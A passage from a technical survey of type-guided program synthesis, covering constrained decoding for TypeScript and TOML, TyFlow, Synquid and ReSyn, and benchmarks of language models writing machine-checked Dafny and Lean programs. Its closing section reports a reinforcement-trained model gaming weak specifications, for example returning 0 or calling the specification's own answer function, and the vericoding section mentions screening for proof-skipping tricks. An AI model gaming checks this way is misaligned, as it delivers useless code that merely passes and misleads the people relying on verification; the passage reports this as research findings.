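The studies applied the constrainer to different sets of programs. Mündler and colleagues first let the model write each program without constraints. If the program compiled, they counted it unchanged as the result of their typed method. Otherwise, they ran the constrained version. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program from the first token.

Mündler and colleagues' procedure replaced only programs that did not compile. Such programs cannot pass any test, so the typed method could only match or beat the unconstrained one in the number of correct programs. If a model had solved the palindrome task with a forward reference, this procedure would have kept the solution, whereas the constrainer in the later study would have blocked it.

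Mündler and colleagues chose this procedure because their tool does not cover all of TypeScript, and they wanted to emulate one that does. The choice is reasonable, since a complete constrainer would not interfere with a program that compiles. Their figures therefore estimate the benefit of a constrainer that does not yet exist, whereas the later figures measure the existing one.

The typed method also gets a second attempt at exactly the tasks where the first attempt failed. If the second run used new random choices, some of the gain may come from trying again. A control that repeated the failed tasks without type constraints would separate the effect of retrying from the effect of the constraints.

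Both results can therefore be correct. Together they suggest that a programmer with an incomplete constrainer can let the model write code without constraints, compile it, and turn on the constraints only after an error.

### Training a model to suit its constrainer

If a model rarely writes what the constrainer blocks, incompleteness should matter less. Biagiola and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the weakest and strongest models to write programs that pass the constrainer's type check. They trained each model on the tasks where fewer than 10% of its programs had passed, about a quarter of each benchmark. The model wrote programs in groups of eight for each task. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the check and 0 otherwise, whether or not it solved the task.

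| Model and benchmark | Correct, unconstrained: before → after | Correct, typed: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 35.7% → 32.8% | 32.0% → 32.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 50.4% → 48.5% | 44.9% → 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 82.3% → 82.0% | 72.3% → 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 79.5% → 80.1% | 70.1% → 76.3% |

On HumanEval, the share of unconstrained programs that passed the check rose from 72% to 92%, and fewer constrained runs exceeded the limit. For Qwen, fine-tuning recovered about half of the loss on HumanEval and two-thirds on MBPP. For Gemma on HumanEval, the two methods became equivalent only because the unconstrained score fell. Biagiola and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favours well-typed programs even when they are wrong.

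Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned the models on tasks from the same benchmarks they used for testing. The reward did not reveal the correct answers, but the experiment does not measure how well the models' learned behaviour generalises to unfamiliar tasks.

### Removing one optional space

The other remedy is a complete constrainer. Because none exists for TypeScript's type system, Biagiola and colleagues turned to TOML, a simple format for configuration files, with lines such as `port = 80`. Their constrainer enforced TOML's syntax but no type rules. They started with the complete grammar and removed one feature at a time. All the restricted grammars can still express the same data. The table shows how often each model's file exactly matched the reference solution, over ten runs on 100 tasks.

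| Constrainer | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No dotted keys, such as `a.b = 1` | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before `=` | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, because almost all of its errors were syntax errors. It made no difference to the largest model, which rarely made syntax errors. Forbidding the space before the equals sign changes only one symbol in one grammar rule, yet it cut the largest model's score by 97%. In most of those runs, the model ran out of time.

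For two of the three models, this small restriction did more harm than forbidding all optional spaces. The damage therefore depends more on how strongly the model tends to write what the constrainer blocks than on how many files the constrainer excludes. Models can do without comments and dotted keys, but a space before the equals sign probably appears throughout their training data.

The experiment is good evidence that completeness matters for syntax. It supports the explanation of the TypeScript results only by analogy, since a type constrainer has to follow scopes and definitions across a whole program. Even a complete grammar misses errors that depend on context, such as defining the same key twice, which accounted for 66 of Qwen2.5's 102 invalid files.

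### TyFlow: typing decisions in place of text

Huang and colleagues instead object that constrained decoding blocks ill-typed programs without teaching the model about types, so it does not improve the model's choice among well-typed ones. In their example, a Java function should return the first odd number in a list. Java automatically converts an `Integer` element to the return type `int`, but the model CodeT5 gave the correct expression a low probability, possibly because it had not learned this conversion rule. With constraints, it wrote a program that was well-typed but wrong.

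TyFlow has a language model choose typing rules, much as Myth uses typing rules to direct its search. At each step, the model either applies a rule to the current goal or fills in an unknown that a rule has left open. The system builds the program as it completes the typing derivation.

Suppose the task is to write the identity function on truth values and apply it to true. The expected program is (λx:bool. x) true. At the start, both the program p and its type t are unknown.

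| Step | Current goal | Rule | Program so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊢ p : t | Application | p₁ p₂ |
| 2 | ⊢ p₁ : t₁ → t₂ | Abstraction | (λx₁:t₃. p₃) p₂ |
| 3 | x₁ : t₃ ⊢ p₃ : t₄ | Variable | (λx:bool. x) p₂ |
| 4 | ⊢ p₂ : bool | Rule for true | (λx:bool. x) true |

In step 1, the application rule requires the program to consist of a function p₁ : t₁ → t₂ and an input p₂ : t₁, where the type t₁ is not yet determined. In step 2, the function becomes a λ-expression whose variable, input type and body are still unknown.

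Under the variable rule in step 3, the body is a variable x₂ of some type t₅, and the context must contain x₂ : t₅. The context contains only x₁ : t₃, and the system cannot compare the two while all four symbols are unknown, so it has the model generate values. The model sets x₁ and x₂ to x, and t₃ and t₅ to bool. The system then confirms that x : bool is in the context. If the model had generated different names for x₁ and x₂, the check would have failed.

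The choice in step 3 also affects the remaining goal. The input type t₁ is the same as t₃, so p₂ must now have type bool. Both true and false fit, and the model can choose correctly between them only by using the written task description.

At each step, the model receives the task description, its earlier decisions and the current goal. The goal includes the variables in scope and their types, so the model does not have to infer them from the program text. For training, a type checker produces the derivation of an existing program, and TyFlow converts that derivation into a sequence of decisions.

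### What TyFlow guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove two theorems about the system:

- Soundness: every program extracted from a completed TyFlow derivation is well-typed.
- Completeness: for every well-typed program, there is a TyFlow derivation from which the system extracts exactly that program.

Both follow from a one-to-one match between TyFlow's derivations and ordinary typing derivations. Each typing rule has one corresponding synthesis rule, and each premise becomes a goal, so the system can translate either kind of derivation into the other without changing its structure.

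TyFlow does not need to solve type inhabitation to be complete. The TypeScript constrainer must establish that a valid ending exists before it accepts a piece of text. TyFlow applies a rule if it fits the current goal, even if one of the new goals later turns out to have no solution. It follows several sequences of decisions in parallel and drops any that fail a check. The theorem guarantees that the right program is among the possible results, but not that the model will find it.

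Both theorems apply only to the type system the researchers implemented. For Java, they implemented a subset without lambda expressions, so the Java results provide little evidence about functions passed as values. SuFu, the other language they tested, is functional.

### Results for the two TyFlow models

Huang and colleagues built TyFlow on CodeT5 (220 million parameters) and T5Gemma2 (2 billion). They compared each version with the same model generating ordinary text.

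| Language | Model | First candidate correct | One of ten correct | Compilation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuFu | CodeT5, 220M | 24.1% | 32.8% | 83.1% |
| SuFu | TyFlow, 220M | 37.9% | 46.6% | 0% |
| SuFu | T5Gemma2, 2B | 29.3% | 37.9% | 61.2% |
| SuFu | TyFlow, 2B | 43.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Java | CodeT5, 220M | 10.5% | 20.9% | 38.5% |
| Java | TyFlow, 220M | 11.9% | 28.4% | 3.5% |
| Java | T5Gemma2, 2B | 17.9% | 35.8% | 15.2% |
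| Java | TyFlow, 2B | 23.2% | 40.3% | 3.1% |

TyFlow removed all compilation errors in SuFu, as the soundness theorem predicts. The few errors that remain in Java come from checks outside the implemented type system, such as the compiler's rule against unreachable code.

The gains in correctness are less certain because the test sets are small. The SuFu test set has 58 tasks, a fifth of the 290 programs. The smaller TyFlow model solved 22 of them at the first attempt, and plain CodeT5 solved 14. The smaller model's gain on the first Java candidate is a single task. The TyFlow models also had an extra round of training on a separate code dataset, to adapt them to the new representation. If the plain models did not have this extra training, it may explain part of the difference.

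### Learning types or filtering errors

Huang and colleagues argue that TyFlow works because it helps a model learn the type system. They tested its parts by adding them one at a time to the smaller model on SuFu.

| Version | First candidate correct | One of ten correct | Compilation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing decisions, no checks | 24.1% | 36.2% | 74.3% |
| With syntax checks | 27.6% | 36.2% | 72.1% |
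| With type checks | 37.9% | 43.1% | 0% |
| With the current goal as input | 37.9% | 46.6% | 0% |

Without type checks, the model that wrote typing decisions did no better on its first attempt than CodeT5 did writing text. Nearly three-quarters of its candidates failed to compile, even though its training data made the typing rules explicit. Most of the improvement came from type checks that discard bad decisions. When the model was shown the current goal, which was meant to help it reason about types, it solved two more tasks within ten candidates but no more on the first attempt.

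In another experiment, CodeT5 wrote the list of typing rules and the program separately. When the rules came first, 64% of its SuFu candidates failed to compile, and when the program came first, 57% did. With plain CodeT5, 83% failed, so writing out the rules may have helped. But a model that applied the rules consistently would have produced far fewer errors.

These results suggest that the model had learned only part of the type system and relied heavily on the checks. The `isPalindrome` example also shows how much a model's next token can depend on a name. Consistently renaming a program's functions and variables does not affect type checking, so it should not affect a model that reasons only from types. Comparing a model's performance before and after renaming would help separate knowledge of types from familiarity with names.

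TyFlow's type checks helped more than filtering finished programs did. Huang and colleagues also had plain CodeT5 write many SuFu programs and discarded those that did not compile. This raised CodeT5's first-candidate score to 31.0% but left its ten-candidate score at 32.8%, well below TyFlow's 46.6%. One likely reason is that TyFlow drops a bad sequence early and uses its place for another.

Huang and colleagues treat this kind of filtering as equivalent to constrained decoding, but the two can give very different results, even with a sound and complete constrainer. Suppose a model begins 90% of its programs with A and 10% with B, and that only 1% of the A programs are well-typed but all of the B programs are. Out of 1,000 programs, a filter that discards the ill-typed ones would keep 9 that begin with A and 100 that begin with B, so about 8% of the programs it keeps begin with A. Constrained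 decoding would still begin 90% of programs with A, because A has a well-typed ending, and would then force the model to produce that unlikely ending. The comparison with filtering therefore doesn't show how TyFlow would perform against constrained decoding.

### Stronger models and rarer languages

All the type experiments used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Both TypeScript studies used the same six models, none with more than 34 billion parameters, and TyFlow's larger model has 2 billion. The newest and largest model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, was tested only in the TOML experiment, where even a complete constrainer did not improve its score.

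A type constrainer can do little for a model that seldom makes type errors, and in the TypeScript results, compilation errors fall as the Gemma models get larger. Constrainers may help more in harder languages. Mündler and colleagues cite tests of leading models of the time in which the share of Rust programs that failed to compile was 18% for OpenAI's o1-mini, 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. For OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data and rely heavily on higher-order functions, the rates were between 40% and 60%. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the figures do not indicate how often current models make such errors.

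Another obstacle is that constrained decoding needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens. When Mündler and colleagues wrote, commercial services returned only the tokens they had sampled, so only the providers could add a type constrainer. Some had already built in a simpler constraint that makes a model's output follow a given data format.

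## Synthesis from refinement types: Synquid

The TypeScript and Java type checkers used to constrain language models would accept a sorting function that returns its input unchanged, because the result is still a list of the right type. A refinement type can exclude that function by attaching a logical condition to the result. *Program Synthesis from Polymorphic Refinement Types* (Polikarpova, Kuraj and Solar-Lezama, 2016) presents Synquid, which takes a refinement type as its specification and searches for a recursive function that provably meets it. Synquid restricts its conditions to a form that a solver can check quickly, whereas Morel's refinement-typed learner for logic programs spent most of its time waiting for a solver.

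### A list type with a length

Suppose a programmer wants a function `replicate` that returns n copies of a value x. An ordinary type for it is Int → a → [a], which a function that always returns the empty list also has. The refinement type is

replicate : n : Nat → x : a → {v : [a] | len v = n}

where Nat is the type of integers greater than or equal to zero and v stands for the result. The function len is a measure, a function that appears in conditions and describes a data structure. The types of the two list constructors define it:

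- [] : {v : [b] | len v = 0}
- Cons : b → xs : [b] → {v : [b] | len v = len xs + 1}

The condition on `replicate` covers only the length of the result, yet the type specifies the function completely. Because the function must work for every type a, it can obtain a value of type a only from x, so every element must be x. If the programmer wrote Int in place of a, a function that returns n zeros would also satisfy the type.

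### From the type to the program

Synquid receives this type along with the list constructors, zero, comparisons, and the functions inc and dec, which add and subtract one. It finds the program in a fraction of a second, as follows.

1. The goal is a function type, so Synquid writes λn. λx. □ and looks for a list of length n. It also adds `replicate` itself to the components, for use in recursive calls, but requires the first argument of such a call to be at least 0 and less than n. This guarantees that the recursion stops.
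2. It tries the empty list under an unknown condition P. The empty list has length 0, so the program is correct if P and n ≥ 0 together imply 0 = n. The weakest suitable condition is n ≤ 0, and the program becomes `if n ≤ 0 then [] else □`.
3. In the remaining branch, n is greater than 0. Synquid eventually tries a recursive call. It discards n and inc n as the first argument immediately, since neither is less than n, but dec n is acceptable.
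4. The candidate for this branch is `Cons x (replicate (dec n) x)`. The recursive call returns a list of length n − 1 and Cons adds one element, so the result has length n.

In step 2, Synquid writes a branch first and then works out the condition under which it is correct, a technique called condition abduction. A simpler search would list possible conditions and try to complete a program for each one.

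### What the solver does

A program can use a value of type {v : Int | v > 5} wherever it needs one of type {v : Int | v > 0}, because v > 5 implies v > 0. Type checking thus becomes a series of implications, which Synquid passes to an SMT solver, a tool Morel's learner also used.

Some implications contain unknown conditions, such as P. To build these conditions, Synquid extracts templates such as ★ ≤ ★ and ★ ≠ ★ from the goal and component types, then replaces each star with a variable in scope. An unknown condition can only be a conjunction of the resulting formulas, so there are finitely many candidates. Types restricted in this way are called liquid types, and earlier researchers had used them to infer conditions for existing programs.

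The number of conjunctions still grows exponentially with the number of formulas. A set of formulas implies a conclusion exactly when it contradicts the conclusion's negation, and solvers can identify which formulas cause a contradiction. Synquid therefore uses a solver to find the smallest contradictory sets instead of trying every combination. When Polikarpova and colleagues replaced this method with a plain breadth-first search, Synquid ran out of time or memory on 37 of their 64 test problems.

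### Rejecting a program before it is complete

Synquid can split a conditional by giving both branches the original goal type and working on them separately. A function call is harder to split because many combinations of function and argument can produce the same result. For example, a call that must return a natural number could subtract one from a positive integer or add one to an integer that is at least −1. Synquid therefore derives requirements that each part must meet, even if meeting them doesn't guarantee that the whole call is correct.

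Suppose the goal is a list of five positive numbers, and Synquid is considering `append xs □`, which joins xs to a list it has not yet chosen. Two kinds of conflict can end the attempt at this point:

- If xs is a list of natural numbers, it may contain 0. No choice for □ can remove it, so the elements have the wrong type.
- If xs contains six positive numbers, the elements are fine but the list is already too long. No list has a length of −1.

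An ordinary checker would check only the complete call, so the search would generate a new candidate for every possible second argument. Polikarpova and colleagues call their method round-trip type checking because type information passes from the goal down to the parts of a call and back up again. Without the early checks on partial calls, Synquid failed on 33 of the 64 problems. Like the λ² experiments, this comparison is strong evidence that precise types reduce the computation needed for search.

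### One library type for many properties

A polymorphic function can take on a different condition each time a program uses it, so nobody has to write a separate version for each property. The library type of `map`, for example, is (a → b) → [a] → [b], with no conditions. If b becomes {v : Int | v > 0}, this type guarantees that `map f xs` contains only positive numbers, provided f returns only positive numbers. If b becomes the type of even numbers, `map f xs` contains only even numbers, provided f returns only even numbers.

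Polymorphism also helps Synquid synthesise recursive functions, such as insertion into a binary search tree. Each node of the tree holds a key, with smaller keys in the left subtree and larger ones in the right. The goal type for inserting x requires only that the result be a search tree whose keys are the old keys and x. When Synquid inserts x into the right subtree of a node with key y, the result must contain only keys greater than y, a condition that is not in the goal type. Because insertion is polymorphic in the key type, Synquid can instantiate that type to {v : a | y < v} in the recursive call. The call then also requires x to be greater than y, which leads Synquid to the correct branch condition. Synquid found the program in under two seconds, but needed more than two minutes without early rejection.

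The library type of a right fold has to include a relation p between a list and the result of folding it. The type requires that p hold between the empty list and the starting value, and that the function passed to the fold preserve p as it adds an element. It then guarantees that p holds between the whole list and the final result, so the type expresses a proof by induction.

Polikarpova and colleagues gave Synquid the fold as its main component and asked for a sorting function that returns an increasing list with the same elements as the input. Synquid instantiated p with "has the same elements as", which determined the type of the missing function. Given an element h and an increasing list with the elements of t, the function must return an increasing list with those elements and h. This is the specification of insertion into a sorted list, and Synquid synthesised that function too, completing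 insertion sort in about two seconds. λ² also derives a specification for the function missing from a fold, but it needs a hand-written rule for each recursion pattern. Synquid derives the specification from the fold's type, although its type system cannot express a suitable type for a left fold.

Conditions can also be variables. Polikarpova and colleagues give list reversal a type that quantifies over every relation r between elements. If r holds between each element and every later one in the input, it must hold in the opposite direction in the output. Because the program has to work for any r, it must reverse the list.

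### What the logic cannot state

Synquid's conditions are written in a decidable logic. This logic includes sets, linear arithmetic and measures such as len, but not quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists") or the product of two variables. A condition also cannot mention an argument that is itself a function. Given limits on the depth of function calls and pattern matching, Synquid either finds a program of the goal type or stops and reports failure.

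The restriction excludes some simple tasks. Polikarpova and colleagues could not specify functions that select the tree nodes matching a predicate, or that insert a tree under each leaf of another. They looked for three problems to borrow from each earlier tool, starting with the hardest, and had to go through ten of λ²'s to find three that the logic could express.

A property such as "xs is a prefix of ys" is naturally defined with a quantifier, as "there exists a list that gives ys when joined to the end of xs". *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) allows such definitions, but checking programs against them is no longer decidable. Its tool, Cataclyst, searches for counterexamples to each candidate program and tries to prove the candidate correct only if it finds none. It solved 59 of 60 problems, nine of which involved "there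 exists". The theorem prover verified 39 of the programs automatically, and the researchers proved the other 20 by hand, mostly without much difficulty. The user must also supply a partial program with holes, a limit on the size of the missing expressions, and a quantity that decreases with each recursive call.

### Results on 64 problems

Synquid solved all 64 problems in its evaluation, all but seven within five seconds. The problems included five sorting algorithms and operations on several kinds of balanced tree. These results used the best search limits for each problem. When problems of the same kind shared one setting, three exceeded the two-minute timeout. The evaluation included only problems expressible in Synquid's logic, which partly explains the perfect score.

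The table compares Synquid with earlier tools on some of the hardest problems reported for those tools. Leon and Jennisys use logical conditions, while Myth and λ² use examples. Lengths are in syntax-tree nodes unless the table gives a number of examples.

| Earlier tool | Problem | Its specification | Synquid's | Its time | Synquid's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leon | Insert into a sorted list | 14 | 8 | 14.1 s | 0.18 s |
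| Leon | Merge sort | 9 | 11 | 14.3 s | 2.1 s |
| Jennisys | Find a key in a search tree | 51 | 6 | 64.8 s | 0.09 s |
| Myth | Insert into a search tree | 20 examples | 8 | 0.37 s | 0.91 s |
| λ² | Remove duplicates from a list | 7 examples | 13 | 231 s | 0.36 s |

The times come from different computers, so small differences between them mean little. Each of Myth's 20 examples for tree insertion contains two complete trees and shows where the new key goes, whereas the refinement type describes only the effect on the set of keys.

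A refinement type can be longer than the program it specifies. For rotating an AVL tree, a kind of balanced search tree, the specification had 104 nodes and the program had 91. For the three main operations on search trees, however, the specifications were less than a sixth as long as the programs. These counts exclude the data type definitions, which several problems share.

Most of the problems came with only a handful of components. Mishra and Jagannathan (2026), in *Liquid Tree Automata*, gave Synquid a library of about 300 functions and asked for a function that returns two lists of limited length. Synquid found no solution in three minutes, while their own tool, Hegel, found one in 15 seconds. Hegel was faster because it stores many candidates in one shared structure and merges those whose conditions the solver finds logically similar. They chose this query to illustrate the difficulty,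 so it shows that Synquid can have difficulty with a large library, but not how often.

### Bounding the running time

Synquid tries small programs first, but a small program can be slow. To remove adjacent duplicates from a list, it returned a program that takes exponential time because of an unnecessary recursive call. *Resource-Guided Program Synthesis* (Knoth, Polikarpova and colleagues, 2019) presents ReSyn, which extends Synquid with types that also limit running time, measured in the paper's tests as the number of recursive calls.

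The types limit the number of recursive calls by assigning units to data, with each call using one unit. If each element of a list carries one unit, a list of n elements allows n recursive calls. For example, a program that finds the common elements of two sorted lists of lengths n and m, with one unit on each element of both, can make at most n + m recursive calls.

- The slow program takes each element of one list and scans the whole of the other for it, which needs about n × m calls. The first scan uses up every unit on the other list. The recursive call needs those units again, so ReSyn rejects the program before it has written the second branch of the conditional.
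- The fast program compares the first elements of the two lists and moves past the smaller one, or past both if they are equal. Each recursive call leaves at least one element behind, and that element's unit pays for the call.

Polymorphism also applies to budgets, because a type variable can stand for a type that carries units. The ordinary type of `map` therefore guarantees that it applies its function to each element at most once. If the function uses the units that an element carries, `map` has no other units for a second application.

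Knoth and colleagues prove that a well-typed program never exceeds the resource bound in its type. They tested ReSyn on 43 of Synquid's problems, since the other 21 need bounds that ReSyn's types cannot express. ReSyn's median synthesis time was about 2.5 times Synquid's, and it found a faster program for only one problem, removing adjacent duplicates. The components supplied for these problems seldom allowed a slow solution in the first place.

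The bounds made more difference when the library made a slow solution easy to find. With a membership test available, Synquid found a slow program for the common elements of two lists in 1.1 seconds, and ReSyn found a fast one in 30.8 seconds. For the elements of one list that are missing from another, the times were 1.3 and 173.5 seconds. When Synquid generated correct programs until one met the time bound, it found none within ten minutes on either task, which supports checking the bound during the search.

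A variant of the type system requires a program to use the same amount of resources on all inputs of the same size. This matters for security because running time can reveal secret data. In one test, ReSyn had to compare the length of a public list with that of a secret one. Without the requirement, the program stopped early when the secret list was shorter, which could reveal its length. With the requirement, the number of recursive calls depended only on the public list. The guarantee does not cover timing differences from other causes, such as the processor's memory cache.

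### Proof for all inputs and weak specifications

Synquid builds a proof as it searches for a program, so the program it returns satisfies its type on every input. By contrast, a program learned from examples is known to be right only on those examples, and someone still has to judge whether it generalises. Synquid's guarantee assumes, among other things, that the solver and the types of the library functions are correct. The program generalises as the user intended only if its type captures that intention.

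The user has to write that type. Someone also has to define the measures and write refinement types for the library functions, though these can be reused across tasks. Synquid infers the conditions inside a program, but when an algorithm needs a recursive helper function, the user usually has to supply the helper's type too, which Polikarpova and colleagues call the creative step. The exception is when a fold or similar component lets Synquid derive the helper's type.

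Specifications written for other purposes may be too weak for synthesis. To test Synquid on types they had not written themselves, Polikarpova and colleagues looked at the 14 case studies in a tutorial on LiquidHaskell, a refinement type checker for Haskell. Only five specified the programs' behaviour strongly enough.

A weak condition can look reasonable and still allow a wrong or useless program. The sorting condition in the table comes from Polikarpova and colleagues, and the other two come from Egolf and Tripakis.

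| Task | Condition | An unwanted program that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | The output is increasing and has the same set of elements as the input | Sort the list and drop repeated elements |
| Insert x into a list | Every element of the old list is in the new one | Return the old list |
| Test whether xs is a prefix of ys | If the answer is true, some list completes xs to ys | Always answer false |

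Synquid's bias toward small programs adds to the risk, because useless programs are often the smallest ones that satisfy the specification. A similar risk arises when a language model writes the specification, since it may produce one that is easy to satisfy.

Examples can exclude some of the unwanted programs that a specification allows. Egolf and Tripakis add one test to their insertion condition, which requires that inserting 3 into [1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3]. This excludes the program that returns the old list. The solution they show puts the new element at the end, so inserting 1 into [2, 3] would give [2, 3, 1]. It meets both the condition and the test, so a user who wanted the list to stay sorted would have to say so in the specification.

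## Machine-checked programs written by language models

Synquid finds a program and proves it correct in the same search. A language model can instead write the program and the proof as text and leave the checking to a separate tool. If the proof contains a mistake, the tool rejects it and the model tries again. Canonical also relies on a separate checker, Lean's, to accept or reject its proofs, but it finds them without a language model.

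### An untrusted author and a trusted checker

George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in 1997 for running programs from untrusted sources. The receiving computer publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The sender attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy, and the receiver checks the proof before running the program. This check is mechanical, even if the proof was hard to find. The receiver does not have to trust the sender or know how the sender found the proof.

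A language model can take the place of the sender. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use the word "vericoding" for writing a program and a proof from a formal specification. They contrast it with vibe coding, in which a model writes code from an informal description and nothing guarantees that the code is right. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The model receives a file that contains the specification, with gaps for the program and the proof.
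2. The model fills the gaps. A script searches the new text for known tricks, such as commands that skip a proof, and inserts it into the original file, so the model cannot rewrite the specification.
3. The checker accepts the file or reports errors. The model reads the errors and tries again, usually up to a limit of five attempts.

A better model succeeds more often, but an accepted proof guarantees the same thing whichever model wrote it.

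### One property in Lean and in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language in which a method can have a contract. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, illustrate it with a method that adds the numbers from 0 up to a given number. With different names, the contract is:

```
method SumTo(k: int) returns (total: int)
  requires k >= 0
  ensures total == k * (k + 1) / 2
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which the caller must meet. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which the method must meet. If the method uses a loop that adds 1, 2, 3 and so on, Dafny also needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass. Here the invariant is total = i(i + 1)/2, where i is the last number added. It holds at the start, when i and the total are both 0. Each pass adds i + 1, which makes the total i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, so the invariant still holds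 for the new i. When the loop ends, i equals k and the invariant becomes the postcondition. Whoever writes the program also writes the invariant, and Dafny passes the algebra to an SMT solver.

In Lean, the same property can be part of the function's type:

```
sumTo : (k : Nat) → { total : Nat // total = k * (k + 1) / 2 }
```

The two slashes mean "such that". The function takes a natural number k and returns a number with a proof that it equals k(k + 1)/2. The function's type is dependent because the type of the result mentions the value k. A Lean author can also give the function the ordinary type Nat → Nat and state the property as a separate theorem, as the vericoding benchmark does. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, the statement of that theorem is also a type.

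In Dafny, the type of SumTo only specifies that it takes and returns integers, and the contract is a logical condition attached to the method. A high success rate in Dafny is therefore evidence about contracts and solvers, but not much about higher-order types. In Lean, the condition is a type, and such types can quantify over functions and other types. For example, one Lean theorem can state that applying map twice gives the same result as applying it once with the composed function, for all functions and all element types. The Lean results are for a language with dependent types, although many of the tasks only require functions on numbers and lists.

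### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (which checks contracts on Rust programs). They took tasks from existing benchmarks and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and used language models to translate many of them between the three languages. They then tested nine models, without special training, on more than 2,000 tasks in each language.

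| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Solved by at least one of the nine models | 82.2% | 44.2% | 26.8% |
| The same, on 172 tasks from Verified Cogen | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| The same, on 62 tasks about very large numbers | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in Dafny, and GPT-5 was the best in Lean and Verus. The last two rows use the same tasks translated into all three languages. Dafny remains well ahead on both sets, so differences in the mix of tasks do not fully explain the gap. The ranking of Lean and Verus reverses on the large-number tasks.

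Bursuc and colleagues give several likely reasons for the differences. Dafny's integers have no size limit, whereas a Verus proof has to show that a machine integer never overflows. Verus is also newer, and models have fewer Verus programs to learn from. The automatic translations often mixed up its two kinds of number types. For Lean, they suspect that the models had trained mainly on mathematical proofs rather than proofs about code. A person writing a Lean proof also sees the remaining goals after every step, while the models received feedback only after each complete attempt.

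The models rarely had trouble writing the program itself. Most failures came from the proof, either from missing invariants in Dafny and Verus or from poorly chosen proof steps in Lean.

### Filling in proofs and writing whole programs

AxDafny, a system by Breen and colleagues, gives a language model up to 20 attempts and keeps notes on the lessons from earlier ones. A second model reviews each file for tricks. AxDafny verified 725 (92.7%) of the 782 existing programs in DafnyBench. DafnyBench supplies the program and the contract, and removes only the invariants and other hints that the solver needs. The task is therefore to complete a proof, which is much easier than vericoding.

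Breen and colleagues compare this result with 86.2% for DafnyPro, the best earlier system they list. However, Bursuc and colleagues had already reported 89.2% for Claude Opus 4.1 on the same 782 tasks, which reduces the lead from 6.5 points to 3.5.

To test whole programs, Breen and colleagues translated 250 competition problems into Dafny. AxDafny verified 56.4% of them, while GPT-5.5 verified 11.6% in a single attempt. On the 50 hardest problems, AxDafny verified 28%. The comparison shows the value of repeated attempts with feedback, which the baseline lacked.

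### Lean results in 2026

The low Lean score of 2025 depended heavily on how the researchers ran the models. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reran 423 of the benchmark's Lean tasks. With the original procedure and no reasoning before the answer, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, only slightly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 had solved on the same tasks. Yao then allowed reasoning and gave the model a record of its earlier attempts and a way to search Lean's mathematics library. With these changes, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks with ten calls to the model and 95.0% with 50. Yao left out the parts of the benchmark with the least reliable specifications, so the 95.0% is not directly comparable to the 26.8% for the whole Lean set.

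Other work tests different skills. *P³* (2026) has the model plan the program and the proof together, so that it can choose a program whose proof will be manageable. *Vero* (2026) requires the model to produce whole repositories with many interdependent modules. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) gives a system of cooperating agents a finished program and a statement about it. The agents must prove that the statement is true or that it is false.

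| Lean tasks | What the system writes | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 423 vericoding tasks | Program and proof | 95.0% | Yao |
| VERINA, 189 short tasks | Program and proof | 72.0%, with Gemini 3 Pro | *P³* |
| 43 repositories | Program and proof | 27 fully solved | *Vero* |
| VERINA, 189 short tasks | Proof or refutation | All 189 | Ganguly and colleagues |
| CLEVER, 143 short tasks | Proof or refutation | 113 | Ganguly and colleagues |
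| 2,000 statements about translated Rust programs | Proof or refutation | 1,054 proved | Ganguly and colleagues |

Without joint planning, Gemini 3 Pro solved 59.3% of VERINA, so the choice of program clearly affects whether the model can prove it correct. Ten of the 43 repositories in *Vero* were not solved by any configuration tested, which the paper attributes more to the organisation of large projects than to the difficulty of single proofs.

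Ganguly and colleagues built the last set in the table because their system had already proved almost everything in the others. A model wrote Rust solutions to programming puzzles, and an existing tool translated them into Lean. The translation keeps the details of real code, so a proof has to rule out overflow, division by zero and access beyond the end of a list. With 30 minutes per statement, the system proved two-thirds of the statements about easy puzzles and 38% of those about hard ones.

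Proofs have also become cheaper. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports Lean proofs of every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark of competition problems in Rust, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The paper comes from a team that sells verification, and it leaves open how well the result carries over to customers' code, where someone must first write the specifications.

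### Training against the checker

A checker's verdict can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to write higher-scoring programs more often. Biagiola and colleagues similarly rewarded their models for passing a type check. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 Dafny tasks. A program earned 1 point if Dafny verified it and 0.1 if it only compiled. On tasks held back from training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

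Tan then read some of the programs and found that the model had exploited weak specifications in many of them. One task asked for the solution to a packing problem, but its postcondition only required the result to be at least zero, and the model's program returned 0. In another task, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it. The model had not altered either specification, and Dafny correctly accepted both programs.

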